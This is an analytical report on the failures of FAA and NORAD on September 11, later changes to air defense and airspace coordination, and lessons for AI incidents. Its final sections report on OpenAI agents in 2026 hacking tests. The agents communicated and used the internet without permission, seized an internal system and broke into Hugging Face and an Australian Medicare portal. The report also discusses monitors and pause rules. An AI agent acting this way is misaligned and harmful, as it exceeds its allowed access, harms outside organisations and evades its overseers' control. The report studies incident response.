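Thomas Kean, the 9/11 Commission's chair, told the Washington Post that he still did not know why NORAD had given its account, which was "just so far from the truth". John Farmer, the commission's senior counsel, later called the official version "almost entirely, and inexplicably, untrue".

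Both inspectors general found no deliberate falsehood. The Defense Department's first report attributed the errors to handwritten logs whose times did not always match and to a lack of effort to establish the facts. It became public only after the New York Times requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to JURIST (2006). The second report, dated September 12, 2006, examined the testimony itself and found "no indication that these statements were intentionally false", according to excerpts in beSpacific's *DOD IG Review of Inaccurate 9/11 Related Testimony by FAA and DOD*.

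The Department of Defense Inspector General's first report mistakenly gave 9:34 as the time the FAA reported American 77's hijacking. At that time, the FAA reported only that the plane was missing.

Zinser interviewed 34 people and was more critical of individuals. The FAA executive and a manager told him they had left out a time for United 93 because they did not think they had an accurate one. He found this unreasonable because the log they were using and a transcript from Cleveland Center both listed 10:07. But he doubted that they were hiding the FAA's late call, because the same chronologies showed that the FAA had also reported United 175 after it crashed. His argument is somewhat persuasive, though a late call about United 175 was much easier to excuse.

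The FAA made a different error in its written answer of May 2003, which said that its Air Force liaison joined a headquarters conference call "immediately" after the first crash and contacted NORAD. She actually joined after the Pentagon was hit. Three executives learned this from her within months, but none told the commission. One had retired by 2006, and Zinser recommended that the FAA consider "appropriate administrative action" against the other two. They said they had expected the liaison to correct the error when the commission's staff interviewed her, but she said nobody had asked her to. Zinser also told the FAA to correct its answer, and cited as a mitigating factor that it had given the commission over 6,000 documents.

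Kara thinks that NORAD did not lie and blames "shoddy staff work" that commanders failed to check. He had also worked for the Defense Department's inspector general and knew how military staffs prepare such briefings, which may have made him more sympathetic to them. His explanation works well for the log entries but less well for Marr, who had approved the Langley launch because of the report about American 11 and did not need a log to know why. The inspectors general found no proof of intent to deceive, but that does not show that everyone was honest.

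### The stand-down claim

Some critics think the changing accounts hide an order to hold the fighters back so that the attacks would succeed. David Ray Griffin, a theologian who wrote a book attacking the commission's report, argued that NORAD could normally get fighters into the air within minutes. He cited Eberhart's statement that the FAA needed about one minute to contact NORAD once it noticed a problem, and the Air Force's figure of two and a half minutes for an F-15 to reach 29,000 feet after a launch order.

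NORAD's first timeline understandably made people suspicious. If NEADS had known about United 175 at 8:43 and American 77 at 9:24, it was fair to ask why no fighter reached either plane. The commission then replaced those times with later ones that largely cleared the military, which could look convenient.

The tapes do not support the claim. On them, Nasypany presses to launch the Langley fighters and later orders them to the White House. Marr did hold those fighters back at first, but he did so because he was worried about fuel, and he launched them after the report about American 11. Griffin's figures also cover only the time after the FAA has called and NEADS has given the order, so they cannot account for the minutes before the call.

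The errors also don't fit a cover-up of a deliberate failure. NORAD claimed far more warning of the last three planes than it had received. Officers hiding such a failure would want to claim that they had heard too late to act.

Faking the tapes and flight data consistently would have taken the cooperation of several agencies, two of which were blaming each other. The FAA made its own recordings and had no reason to help the military by showing that it had called late. Charles Pereira of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents, also helped the 9/11 Commission's staff reconstruct the flight data.

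One NEADS tape may have lost material, and the FAA did not record the phone lines at its Washington operations center before September 11, so nobody can rule out every private conversation. But a secret order would have had to affect what NEADS did, and its staff can be heard on the recordings trying to find the planes.

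## What has changed since, and how has it worked?

The FAA and the military had replaced much of the system that failed by March 2004, when NORAD accepted the 9/11 Commission's account. Controllers now report suspected hijackings on a phone line that is always open and that NORAD monitors. NORAD's commander said in 2002 that commanders below the president could order an airliner shot down if there was no time to reach the president. But the FAA has made at least one alarming mistake on the new line. The military's use of a laser near the Mexican border also led the FAA to close airspace over Texas twice in February 2026.

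### The open line

The FAA began by revising its instructions to controllers. The first revision was *Air Traffic Orders and Procedures Related to Unlawful Interference (HIJACK) Aboard Aircraft* (2001), a notice dated September 13. The agency has since cancelled the notice and does not publish its text.

Zinser also reviewed the hijacking rules as they stood in 2006. He found that on September 11, three FAA divisions had shared responsibility for handling hijackings. Between them they had five procedures for notifying the military, all of them indirect. Under the new policy, an air traffic facility reports a hijacked or suspicious aircraft directly on the Domestic Events Network (DEN).

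The Domestic Events Network (DEN) is a permanently open conference call that the FAA runs from its operations center in Washington. In 2006, NORAD, its northeastern sector and the Department of Homeland Security were among those listening continuously. The FAA's *Section 4. Supplemental Duties*, part of its order on running air traffic facilities, requires every Center and every facility in the Washington area to be on the line. Approach controllers elsewhere join when the president is nearby or during major security events. A facility without a dedicated connection can dial a toll-free number.

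On September 11, a lack of secure phone numbers helped keep the FAA off the Pentagon's conference call. The Domestic Events Network (DEN) avoids this problem because participants join by calling an ordinary toll-free number. The FAA describes the network's premise as "a need to share versus a need to know".

Kara explains in a *9-11* essay how the FAA finally joined the Pentagon's call that morning. At about 10:15 Rayford Brooks, a civilian, was listening from an office at Herndon that reserves airspace for large military movements and things like falling rocket boosters. The office had secure phones, which is probably why the FAA was represented by someone who knew so little about hijackings.

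The same essay traces the DEN to that morning. Steve Culbertson, the FAA's liaison at NEADS, was looking for a secure phone a few minutes after 9:30 and thought he had a line by about 10:15. According to Leslie Filson's notes, the DEN grew out of the work that Culbertson and Bill Ayers, a military airspace manager, did that day.

### The chain in 2001 and in 2026

Only part of the current procedure is public. The FAA's *Sensitive Procedures and Requirements for Special Operations* (2025) is the successor to the agency's 1998 order. The FAA publishes a statement of purpose for it but not the text. The public companion order is the FAA's *Non-Sensitive Procedures and Requirements for Special Operations* (2026). Its first eight chapters cover such matters as military exercises, refueling and training routes, and none has a section on hijackings.

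The FAA's *Section 5. Forwarding Information*, which is undated and may no longer be current, describes hijack escorts. The FAA's coordinator on the DEN announces which military unit will provide the escort. The Center then gives the hijacked plane's position, direction, altitude and type to the NORAD sector or the military unit.

| Step | September 11, 2001 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| A Center suspects a hijacking | It tells its regional office, which tells FAA headquarters | It reports directly on the DEN |
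| The military hears | When the FAA's hijack coordinator calls the Pentagon | At once, because NORAD monitors the DEN |
| Someone approves an escort | The secretary of defense | Not public |
| The Center learns which unit is coming | From the Pentagon, through the hijack coordinator | From the coordinator on the DEN, according to the undated FAA text |
| Someone orders a shootdown | The president or the secretary of defense | The president if there is time, otherwise certain commanders, as NORAD described it in 2002 |

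Under the present rule, the FAA would have saved the most time on United 93, because NEADS heard about the hijacking 35 minutes after Cleveland Center knew. Cleveland's managers would have reported the bomb threat on a line that NORAD was already on, instead of waiting for Herndon to answer their question about fighters.

Staff at Indianapolis Center would probably also have heard about American 11 before American 77 disappeared, and would then have been unlikely to spend so long looking for a crash site.

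The open line would not have solved every problem, because people still have to speak up. NEADS and Cleveland Center talked by phone about Delta 1989 while Cleveland was tracking the hijacked United 93, and nobody at Cleveland mentioned it. False reports would also have spread faster. If Boston's managers had reported on a DEN that American 11 was still flying, every agency would have heard it at once, although someone who knew better might have corrected it.

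Zinser also found that four of the five old procedures were still in effect alongside the new one in August 2006, almost five years after the attacks. A manager who looked up the rules could have found an old, slow procedure and followed it in good faith. Zinser recommended that the FAA get rid of the procedures that duplicated or contradicted the new policy.

Zinser also looked at how the FAA recorded calls, since recordings had allowed the commission to correct the official accounts. By 2006 the FAA was recording most of the lines at its Washington operations center, including the DEN. It usually kept the recordings for six months, but no formal policy required this, and Zinser asked for one. The priority lines used by the secretary of transportation, the FAA administrator and the deputy administrator were still unrecorded, so if senior officials again had to decide whether to ask for fighters,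 their calls about it might not be recorded.

If the Secret Service or another outside agency makes a security-related request to an air traffic facility, the facility must now refer it to the DEN "unless critical or a life or death situation". On September 11, the Secret Service's request for fighters reached Andrews through FAA headquarters and the control tower, without NORAD's knowledge. The current rule would send most such requests to a line that NORAD can hear, but the exception is broad, and the people involved that day would surely have thought it applied.

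The instructions for pilots have changed less than those for controllers. The FAA's public guidance on hijackings, *ENR 1.13 Unlawful Interference*, is still written for a pilot who is flying the plane and can send hijacking code 7500. The pilot should try to stay at or below 400 knots, preferably between 10,000 and 25,000 feet, and fly toward the destination the hijacker has announced. These instructions would not help if hijackers had killed the crew. Under the same guidance, if a pilot sends the code but does not answer a request to verify it, the controller stops asking, follows the flight and notifies the authorities.

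### Radar, liaison officers and patrols

The FAA listed its other improvements in the June 2004 news release defending itself. According to AVweb, they included closer coordination with NORAD, shared radar information and instant communications with other agencies. Shared radar would have mattered most for American 77, though it would not have identified the plane, which was an unlabeled echo on the FAA's own screens.

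Liaison officers were already in place in 2001. Kara describes a military liaison office at FAA headquarters, with officers from each service, and others in the FAA's regional offices. The FAA had its own liaison officers at NORAD's main commands. None of the military officers at the FAA was responsible for managing a crisis. The Pentagon staffed a cell of Air Force reservists at Herndon only three days a month, and September 11 happened to be one of them, but the cell played no part in the response to the four planes. Its job was to arrange military flights, which it did well in the hours after the attacks. More than additional officers of this kind, the FAA needed a rule that the people watching the planes should tell the military directly.

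The larger military change was Operation Noble Eagle, the air defense mission that began with the attacks. According to Jones, the Air Force had to guard against further air attacks on Canada, Guam, Alaska and Hawaii as well as the continental United States.

According to the 2002 magazine article *The Return of NORAD*, which Kara summarizes, NORAD scrambled fighters seven times between September 10 and October 10, 2000, counting exercises. In the same period of 2001, it scrambled them 41 times and also diverted fighters already on patrol 48 times. Kara points out that these 89 events average only about three a day across all of North America, and alarm was naturally at its height in those weeks.

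The number of diversions matters more, because a fighter already on patrol does not need time to get airborne. On September 11, the Otis fighters took off 15 minutes after NEADS heard about American 11. It also helped that NORAD's staff were doing this daily. In the year before the attacks, there were seven scrambles a month for the whole continent, so many of the staff could have gone weeks without handling one.

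Jones credits the success of Noble Eagle partly to faster notification by the FAA and better coordination with NORAD. She was writing an Air Force history, and success mostly means that nobody has repeated the attacks. Locked cockpit doors, airport screening and passengers who would now resist hijackers also contributed a lot to that. Her claim that notification improved is easier to accept than her claim that it explains the result.

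### Who may order an airliner shot down now?

General Eberhart described the new arrangement in *The Return of NORAD*. "If there's time, we'd go all the way to the President," he said, according to Kara's quotation. If there was not, the standing orders had "been pushed down". The article named three commanders who held the authority:

- Major General Larry Arnold, who commanded the air defense of the continental United States.
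- Lieutenant General Norman Schwartz, at Elmendorf Air Force Base in Alaska.
- Admiral Dennis Blair, the head of Pacific Command in Hawaii.

With this delegated power on September 11, Arnold could have decided himself whether to shoot down United 93 as soon as he knew where it was going, without waiting for Cheney's permission to come down through the Pentagon and NORAD.

The delegation would not have helped at NEADS, where Marr and his officers withheld the permission because they did not know how the pilots should use it. All three named commanders were also well above the level of an air defense sector. The 2002 arrangement shortened the chain from the top, but it did not amount to the "weapons free" instruction that the Andrews pilots received.

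The next relevant official text is the Joint Chiefs' standing rules of engagement of June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a partly redacted copy to John Greenewald, who runs a website of declassified documents. The secretary of defense approves the rules, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs issues them.

The 2005 instruction contains two sets of rules. The rules of engagement mostly govern operations abroad, and they let a commander use any lawful weapon or tactic that a higher authority has not restricted. The rules for the use of force govern most military work inside the country, such as helping the police, and a commander needs the secretary's approval to use weapons those rules do not list. Air defense is an exception and comes under the rules of engagement even over US territory, unless the secretary directs otherwise.

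This is very different from the 2001 hijacking instruction, which barred commanders from using military aircraft as gun platforms against suspected hijackers. But much now depends on what kind of event officials think they face. A hijacking to seek asylum is a police matter and a hijacking to hit a building is an air attack, but the two may look the same on radar for much of the flight.

The rules also give commanders the right and duty to defend their own units, and other US forces nearby, against a hostile act or a clear intention to commit one. This would not by itself settle whether a pilot could fire on an airliner heading for an office tower.

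Another provision is relevant to what happened at NEADS, where officers withheld the shootdown order. Commanders at every level may tighten rules that the secretary has approved, but they must tell the secretary as soon as practicable. Officers who withheld such an order today would have to tell the secretary, but that might still take a while because the provision sets no deadline.

The Pentagon withheld parts of the 140 pages, saying they concern military plans, weapons or operations. The general part is public but does not name the commanders who can order a shootdown. The DEN is not for classified information, so a decision to fire would presumably be sent another way, and the people deciding and the people tracking the plane could again be on different calls.

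As of 2026, the president can order a shootdown, and the secretary of defense approves the rules that govern it. In 2002, at least three commanders could also authorize one in an emergency, and there is no sign that the Pentagon has withdrawn that authority. The names of those who hold it now and the conditions they must meet are not public.

This secrecy makes some sense, since a hijacker who knew the conditions could try to stay just short of them. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the rules are clear enough for someone like Marr to pass on. Pilots also need a way to check that an order is real. Kara writes that the Langley pilots carried authentication tables for this on September 11, while the Andrews pilots told him they did not.

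### The German ruling

Germany set out its shootdown authority in a public law, the Aviation Security Act, which took effect in January 2005. The act let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it against people's lives and there was no other way to stop it. Several frequent flyers, one of them an airline captain, challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared the shootdown provision void on February 15, 2006.

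One of the court's reasons concerned the division of powers. The constitution let the armed forces help the German states after natural disasters and very serious accidents, but, in the court's view, not with military weapons.

The more important reason was human dignity. The court held that if the state kills the innocent passengers and crew of a hijacked plane to save other people, it treats them as objects and uses their deaths as a means of rescue. The court had no such objection to shooting down a plane that carried only attackers, because they are responsible for the danger and can end it by giving up.

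The court considered the main arguments of the law's defenders. They argued that the passengers would die anyway, and the court answered that a life has the same protection however little of it is left. They argued that anyone who boards a plane accepts the risk, which the court called unrealistic. They also argued that the state has a duty to protect the people on the ground. The court agreed, but said the state could use only means that the constitution allows.

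The judges also doubted that a minister would know enough to decide, because the situation on board can change within minutes and reports reaching the ground may already be out of date.

The events of September 11 support the concern that a minister on the ground might not know what is happening in the air. Cheney authorized fighters to engage United 93 after it had crashed, and about twenty minutes later he authorized them to take out an aircraft that turned out to be a medical helicopter. United 93's passengers had also tried to retake the plane, which a minister might not have known.

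The main argument does not depend on uncertainty, however, and it is harder to accept when the facts are clear. Suppose everyone knows that a plane will hit a full stadium in two minutes. If the air force holds its fire, the passengers will die anyway, along with many equally innocent people on the ground. Under the court's reasoning, the state still may not kill the passengers, even to prevent more killing. Someone who thinks a government is as responsible for the deaths it allows as for those it causes will not be convinced, and probably no fact about hijackings could settle the disagreement.

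Franz Josef Jung, then Germany's defense minister, said in 2007 that he would order a hijacked airliner shot down despite the court's ruling, on the grounds that an emergency could justify going beyond the law. The court had left open whether someone who did this would be guilty of a crime. A German minister might therefore have to break the law and answer for it afterwards. In the United States, a general may already have permission under rules that are not public.

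The court later softened its first reason but not its second. In 2012 it accepted that the armed forces could use military weapons inside Germany in exceptional, catastrophic situations. In 2013 it added that only the federal government as a whole could order this, even in an emergency, and not the defense minister alone. This requirement guards against a rash decision but would slow the response, and on September 11 American officials had trouble getting three or four people on the same call.

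### The governor's plane

The new arrangements had an embarrassing test on June 9, 2004, when officials evacuated the Capitol because of an approaching plane. It was carrying the governor of Kentucky to Reagan National Airport for former President Ronald Reagan's funeral. About a week later, Eberhart told the commission that NORAD could now shoot down all four planes.

Zinser summarizes a House aviation subcommittee report on the incident. The FAA let the governor's plane into the protected zone around Washington, which had a radius of about 30 miles and reached up to 18,000 feet, even though the plane's transponder was not working. The FAA then announced on the DEN that the plane had a transponder signal and was missing only its altitude reading. When a radar echo with no transponder data appeared, the FAA did not recognize it as the governor's plane.

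Anyone who believed the announcement would have been looking for a labeled plane, so the unlabeled echo must have seemed like a second, unexplained aircraft.

Two of the faults of September 11 recurred in 2004. People who knew what the plane was did not get that information to those who needed it, and an unlabeled radar echo again proved very hard to identify. But the agencies heard about the plane promptly, whereas the military in 2001 had learned too little too late. They had time to evacuate the Capitol, and nobody fired, although the information they received was wrong.

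The FAA responded by requiring every plane entering the zone to have a working transponder that reported its altitude. It also ordered refresher training for all controllers, which covered how to communicate on the DEN. The agency told Zinser that its errors had caused no similar incident since then, but this was its own assessment and covered only about two years.

### The collision near Reagan National

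In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the FAA and the Army had not shared safety data about the alarming number of close calls around the airport and had failed to address the risk, according to *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (2026), an Associated Press report in Military Times.

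This was an accident in ordinary traffic, with no hijacker to find and no order to wait for, so most of the faults of 2001 do not apply. But as in 2001, each agency had information the other needed, and no one was responsible for putting it together.

The DEN is meant for reporting problems as they emerge, so it was the wrong tool for detecting a pattern of close calls that had built up over time. A controller would have had no reason to announce on an emergency line that helicopters often came too near airliners. The two agencies could therefore have a good system for reporting a hijacking within seconds and still miss a danger that showed up only in their accumulated records.

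### El Paso

Thirteen months later, the FAA was this time the agency that lacked information. Late on Tuesday, February 10, 2026, it ordered the airspace around El Paso, Texas, closed up to 18,000 feet for ten days. It lifted the order roughly eight hours later, according to the CNN report *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace* (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026). Airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, and some medical flights had to take other routes.

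The cause was a high-energy laser for destroying drones, which the military wanted to use near Fort Bliss, an Army base next to the city's airport. FAA and Pentagon officials had planned to meet on February 20 to discuss the danger to civilian planes, but the Pentagon did not want to wait. The FAA's flight ban would have expired the day after the meeting, which suggests that the agency chose its length to keep planes away until the two sides had talked.

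Most of the details come from unnamed officials, and the accounts differ. Sources told the Associated Press that the Pentagon had let US Customs and Border Protection use the laser earlier that week without coordinating with the FAA. CNN could not establish whether the military had used the laser on the Tuesday or Wednesday. Sources in CBS News' *Airspace closure followed spat over drone-related tests and party balloon shoot-down* said that the two departments had coordinated for months and that the FAA had been assured airliners were safe. Pentagon officials also believed they had complied with the federal law on protecting certain facilities from drones.

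Both accounts could be true if the Pentagon had told the FAA about the program in general but the two had not agreed on when to start it. That would fit the anger on both sides.

According to CBS, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford closed the airspace without alerting the White House, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security. The FAA had no power to stop the laser, but it could clear the airspace, as Ben Sliney had done from Herndon in 2001. The White House chief of staff's office discussed the closure at a regular meeting the next morning, and the FAA lifted it within minutes.

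The choice of target was also a problem. CBS's sources said the operators had used the anti-drone technology earlier that week on what seemed to be foreign drones, and had shot down a party balloon. One official said they had also disabled at least one Mexican cartel drone.

In El Paso, as on September 11, agencies failed to consult each other, there was confusion over what was in the air, and the White House learned late what an agency had done. On September 11, Cleveland's managers waited on a slow chain of approvals for permission that never came. In El Paso, both agencies acted quickly, apparently without waiting for anyone, and the trouble came from how easily each could act alone.

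As in 2001, the public explanation was in doubt from the start. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA and the Pentagon had acted against an incursion by cartel drones and that the threat was over. Such drones may have been present, but they do not explain the closure by themselves. In 2024 the general in charge of Northern Command told senators that there were more than a thousand incursions a month along the border, and CNN noted that these had not led to closures like this one. Reporters had a competing account within a day, whereas correcting NORAD's timeline of September 11 took more than two years.

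### The border agency's drone

On February 26, about two weeks after the closure, the military used the laser again to shoot down a drone that it considered threatening. The drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, according to *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026). The FAA closed more airspace, this time around Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso.

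On the border, the military fired on a drone that belonged to another part of its own government, which had used the laser earlier in the month. The NEADS staff had feared making this kind of mistake on September 11, when an unknown aircraft over the White House turned out to be one of their own fighters. Nobody was on board the drone, but the same mistake with an airliner could have killed everyone on the plane.

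The military already had to notify the FAA formally whenever it took action against a drone in US airspace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After airspace snafus, Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests* (2026). But notifying the FAA would not have saved the border agency's drone unless someone had also asked that agency what it was flying.

In March, the FAA and the military agreed to test the laser together at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico to address what the military called "FAA safety concerns". The FAA had wanted to discuss those concerns before anyone fired the laser, but the tests came about a month after the first closure. Senator Tammy Duckworth, a former Army helicopter pilot, had called for an independent investigation.

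The agencies have since announced more joint measures. In October 2026 the Departments of Transportation, War (the Pentagon's new name) and Homeland Security restricted drone flights up to 400 feet within 1.15 miles of the Mexican border, according to *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions* (Gallegos, 2026). The restrictions should leave the military with fewer harmless private drones to mistake for threats, but they don't address mistakes involving government drones.

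In November those three departments and the Departments of Energy and Justice signed a memorandum on using anti-drone technology. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026), which carries the Pentagon's announcement, describes a joint process for evaluating the equipment and deploying it safely. The FAA and the Pentagon had finished a safety assessment of the laser by then.

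A common process is a sensible response to the El Paso dispute over whether the laser was safe near airliners and who had to agree. It is less clearly suited to Fort Hancock, where the operators needed to know within minutes whose drone they were looking at. An evaluation of the laser months earlier could not have given them that information.

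## Do these lessons apply to AI incidents that move faster than governments can confer?

Some of the lessons of September 11 apply to AI incidents, though speed has not been the main problem so far. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, which are programs that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, broke into another company's systems and an Australian government website. Governments would have had days or weeks to confer about both intrusions if they had known about them. OpenAI took nine days to realize what its agents had done in the first case, and it told the Australian government about the second after 84 days.

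### Who has compared AI with September 11?

In the Oman Observer opinion article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly compared that summer's AI incidents to the warnings US officials received before the September 11 attacks, such as a memo about suspicious students at Arizona flight schools. Easterly, who ran the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, wants AI companies and security officials to meet every week and report to one senior White House official. That official could order government tests of AI systems, convene an emergency response and take the gravest risks to the president.

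Easterly writes about what officials missed before the attacks and does not discuss the FAA, NORAD or the shootdown order. Her proposal for a single accountable official is still relevant to them, because on September 11 nobody was in a position to connect the three conference calls.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government's ability to respond to AI threats, concludes that officials may need information and legal powers before an emergency begins. It mentions the measures taken after September 11 only as a topic for future research. HSToday's *A 9/11 Retrospective* treats AI as a remedy, and suggests that software could have detected the unusual cluster of flight students.

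None of these sources compares what the FAA and NORAD did that morning with how anyone handled an AI incident. The comparisons that follow are this report's own, and no published work has critiqued them.

### How long did notice take in 2026?

The table gives US dates for the intrusions and Australian dates for the email about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
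|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | July 11–13 | June 18 |
| OpenAI knew its agents were involved | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI told the target | July 20 | September 10 |
| From the start of the intrusion to OpenAI's knowing | 9 days | Up to 55 days |
| From OpenAI's knowing to its telling the target | Same day | At least 29 days |

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards for the tests and ran them in a computing environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The study was done for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

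OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. A technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

- Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On July 5, another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal system. They took the system offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on July 7.

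The managers responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs. According to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the attack began on July 11 and the agents did much of the work within 13 hours.

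Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Neither company realized that OpenAI's agents had carried out the intrusion. On July 19 OpenAI received an alert about other activity on its systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company on July 20. The two companies compared their evidence and found that it matched.

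The Medicare case went more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. An agent assigned to research medical spending had got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, while reviewing past agent runs. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia takes security tips from the public.

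The agency did not see the email until its daily inbox check the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the weakness on September 15, told Australia's cyber intelligence agency at 5:26 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6:00. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on September 19, nine days after the email.

The email went wrong in much the same way as Indianapolis Center's message about American 77, which reached the Air Force as a probable crash. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", and the people who read the email treated it as a website flaw and rated its impact "low". That rating may have been fair, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. But the news that an AI agent had broken into a government system was important whatever the impact, and it took longest to reach the people who would have cared.

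OpenAI had a better opportunity on September 1, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister. The breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report relaying Guardian Australia. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had learned that it was better to give notice even with partial information. The FAA's hijacking procedure had the same weakness of waiting for certainty, because its coordinator could request fighters only for a "confirmed" hijacking.

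Outsiders have not fully checked OpenAI's account of what it noticed and when. Wijk and colleagues write that their investigation did not cover the company's own. CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI engaged to validate key findings, was also assisting OpenAI's lawyers. NORAD's first timeline of September 11 was likewise an account of its own performance, and the 9/11 Commission needed subpoenas to correct it. OpenAI's dates may still be right. Several of them are embarrassing to the company, and the Australian documents independently support the date of the email.

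On September 11, the FAA's Centers took between 8 and 35 minutes to report a suspected hijacking to NEADS. Those minutes mattered because the planes were in the air for so little time. The AI delays were hundreds or thousands of times longer. A 13-hour attack leaves time for a phone call, but it would have ended long before the Australian government finished passing its email upward.

### Reporting deadlines

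Several governments now set deadlines for AI companies to report serious incidents. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours.

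These reporting deadlines start running only when the company learns of an incident, so none would have shortened the nine days before OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident. But if Australia had had a rule like California's and the Medicare incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 27, two weeks before it sent the email. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due by August 15.

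Some incidents may also fall outside reporting requirements. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be.

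At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that, in practice, companies still decide how, when and what to report. OpenAI's own scheme for publishing incidents puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI announced the scheme on September 16 with six reports, which did not include the Medicare breach.

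The deadlines also apply to reports to governments. A hospital or ministry whose systems an agent has entered needs to know as soon as the AI company does, and a report to a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento doesn't guarantee that. OpenAI told the inquiry it would now notify affected organizations immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), but this is one company's promise.

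### Settling authority in advance

On September 11, the permission to shoot reached NEADS late, and NEADS did not pass it to the pilots. An obvious lesson is to decide beforehand who may act, but the Hugging Face case supports this only partly. The staff who investigated the alert on June 27 seem to have had the power to stop the test, but they judged that they did not need to.

They lacked a rule about when to stop, and OpenAI has since written one. Automated monitors now examine the reasoning and actions of its agents, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

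This reverses the FAA's old rule, because OpenAI's staff must confirm that an alarm is false before letting the agents continue. If the new rule had applied on June 27, finding agents where they weren't supposed to be would probably have been enough to stop the test. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

The rule is sensible, but the company can change it. OpenAI has also said that it will slow or stop systems it cannot safeguard, but OpenAI would decide when that applies.

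Governments have fewer ready powers for AI incidents. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to order a general-purpose AI model withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, according to The Next Web (2026). This power would not obviously have helped in the Hugging Face incident, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

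U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene (Buie-Moltz 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*).

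The nearest federal precedent for naming a lead agency is a 2016 presidential directive on cyberattacks, which divided the lead among three agencies. The Justice Department investigated the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security helped the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence handled intelligence. The directive would be a poor fit for an incident like Hugging Face's, in which the agents' developer has most of the evidence and is the only one able to stop them.

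### Direct lines between operators

Jones judged that the air defense response on September 11 depended perhaps most on communication within and between the FAA and NORAD. The AI cases support this lesson well. On July 20, OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence within a day of talking about it. In the Medicare case, the email sat unread for a day and a half, a delay that a phone call to the agency's security staff might have avoided.

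But the two companies had also been in contact on July 17, and it achieved nothing. A direct line helps only if the people on it know the relevant facts and think to mention them. Cleveland Center's staff were on the phone with NEADS and did not mention United 93. OpenAI had even less to share on July 17 because it did not yet know about its own agents.

The FAA's open line, the Domestic Events Network, works because a limited number of air traffic facilities and agencies need to be on it. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about the behavior of its agents. An AI company cannot keep a line open to every website owner, and nobody knows in advance which website an agent will turn to.

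A permanent line between AI companies, the big hosting firms and national cybersecurity agencies would be more practical. Hugging Face could then have announced the attack on it while it was happening, and each AI company could have checked whether its own agents were involved. Easterly's weekly council would be too slow for that, but it could have helped with the warning signs that built up over six weeks from late May to early July.

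### Actors who do not announce themselves

OpenAI relied on its test environment to contain the agents, much as the FAA's old procedure relied on the hijacked pilot to report the hijacking. Until this summer, the company mainly monitored agents' reasoning when employees used its models for coding, and monitored research tests less closely.

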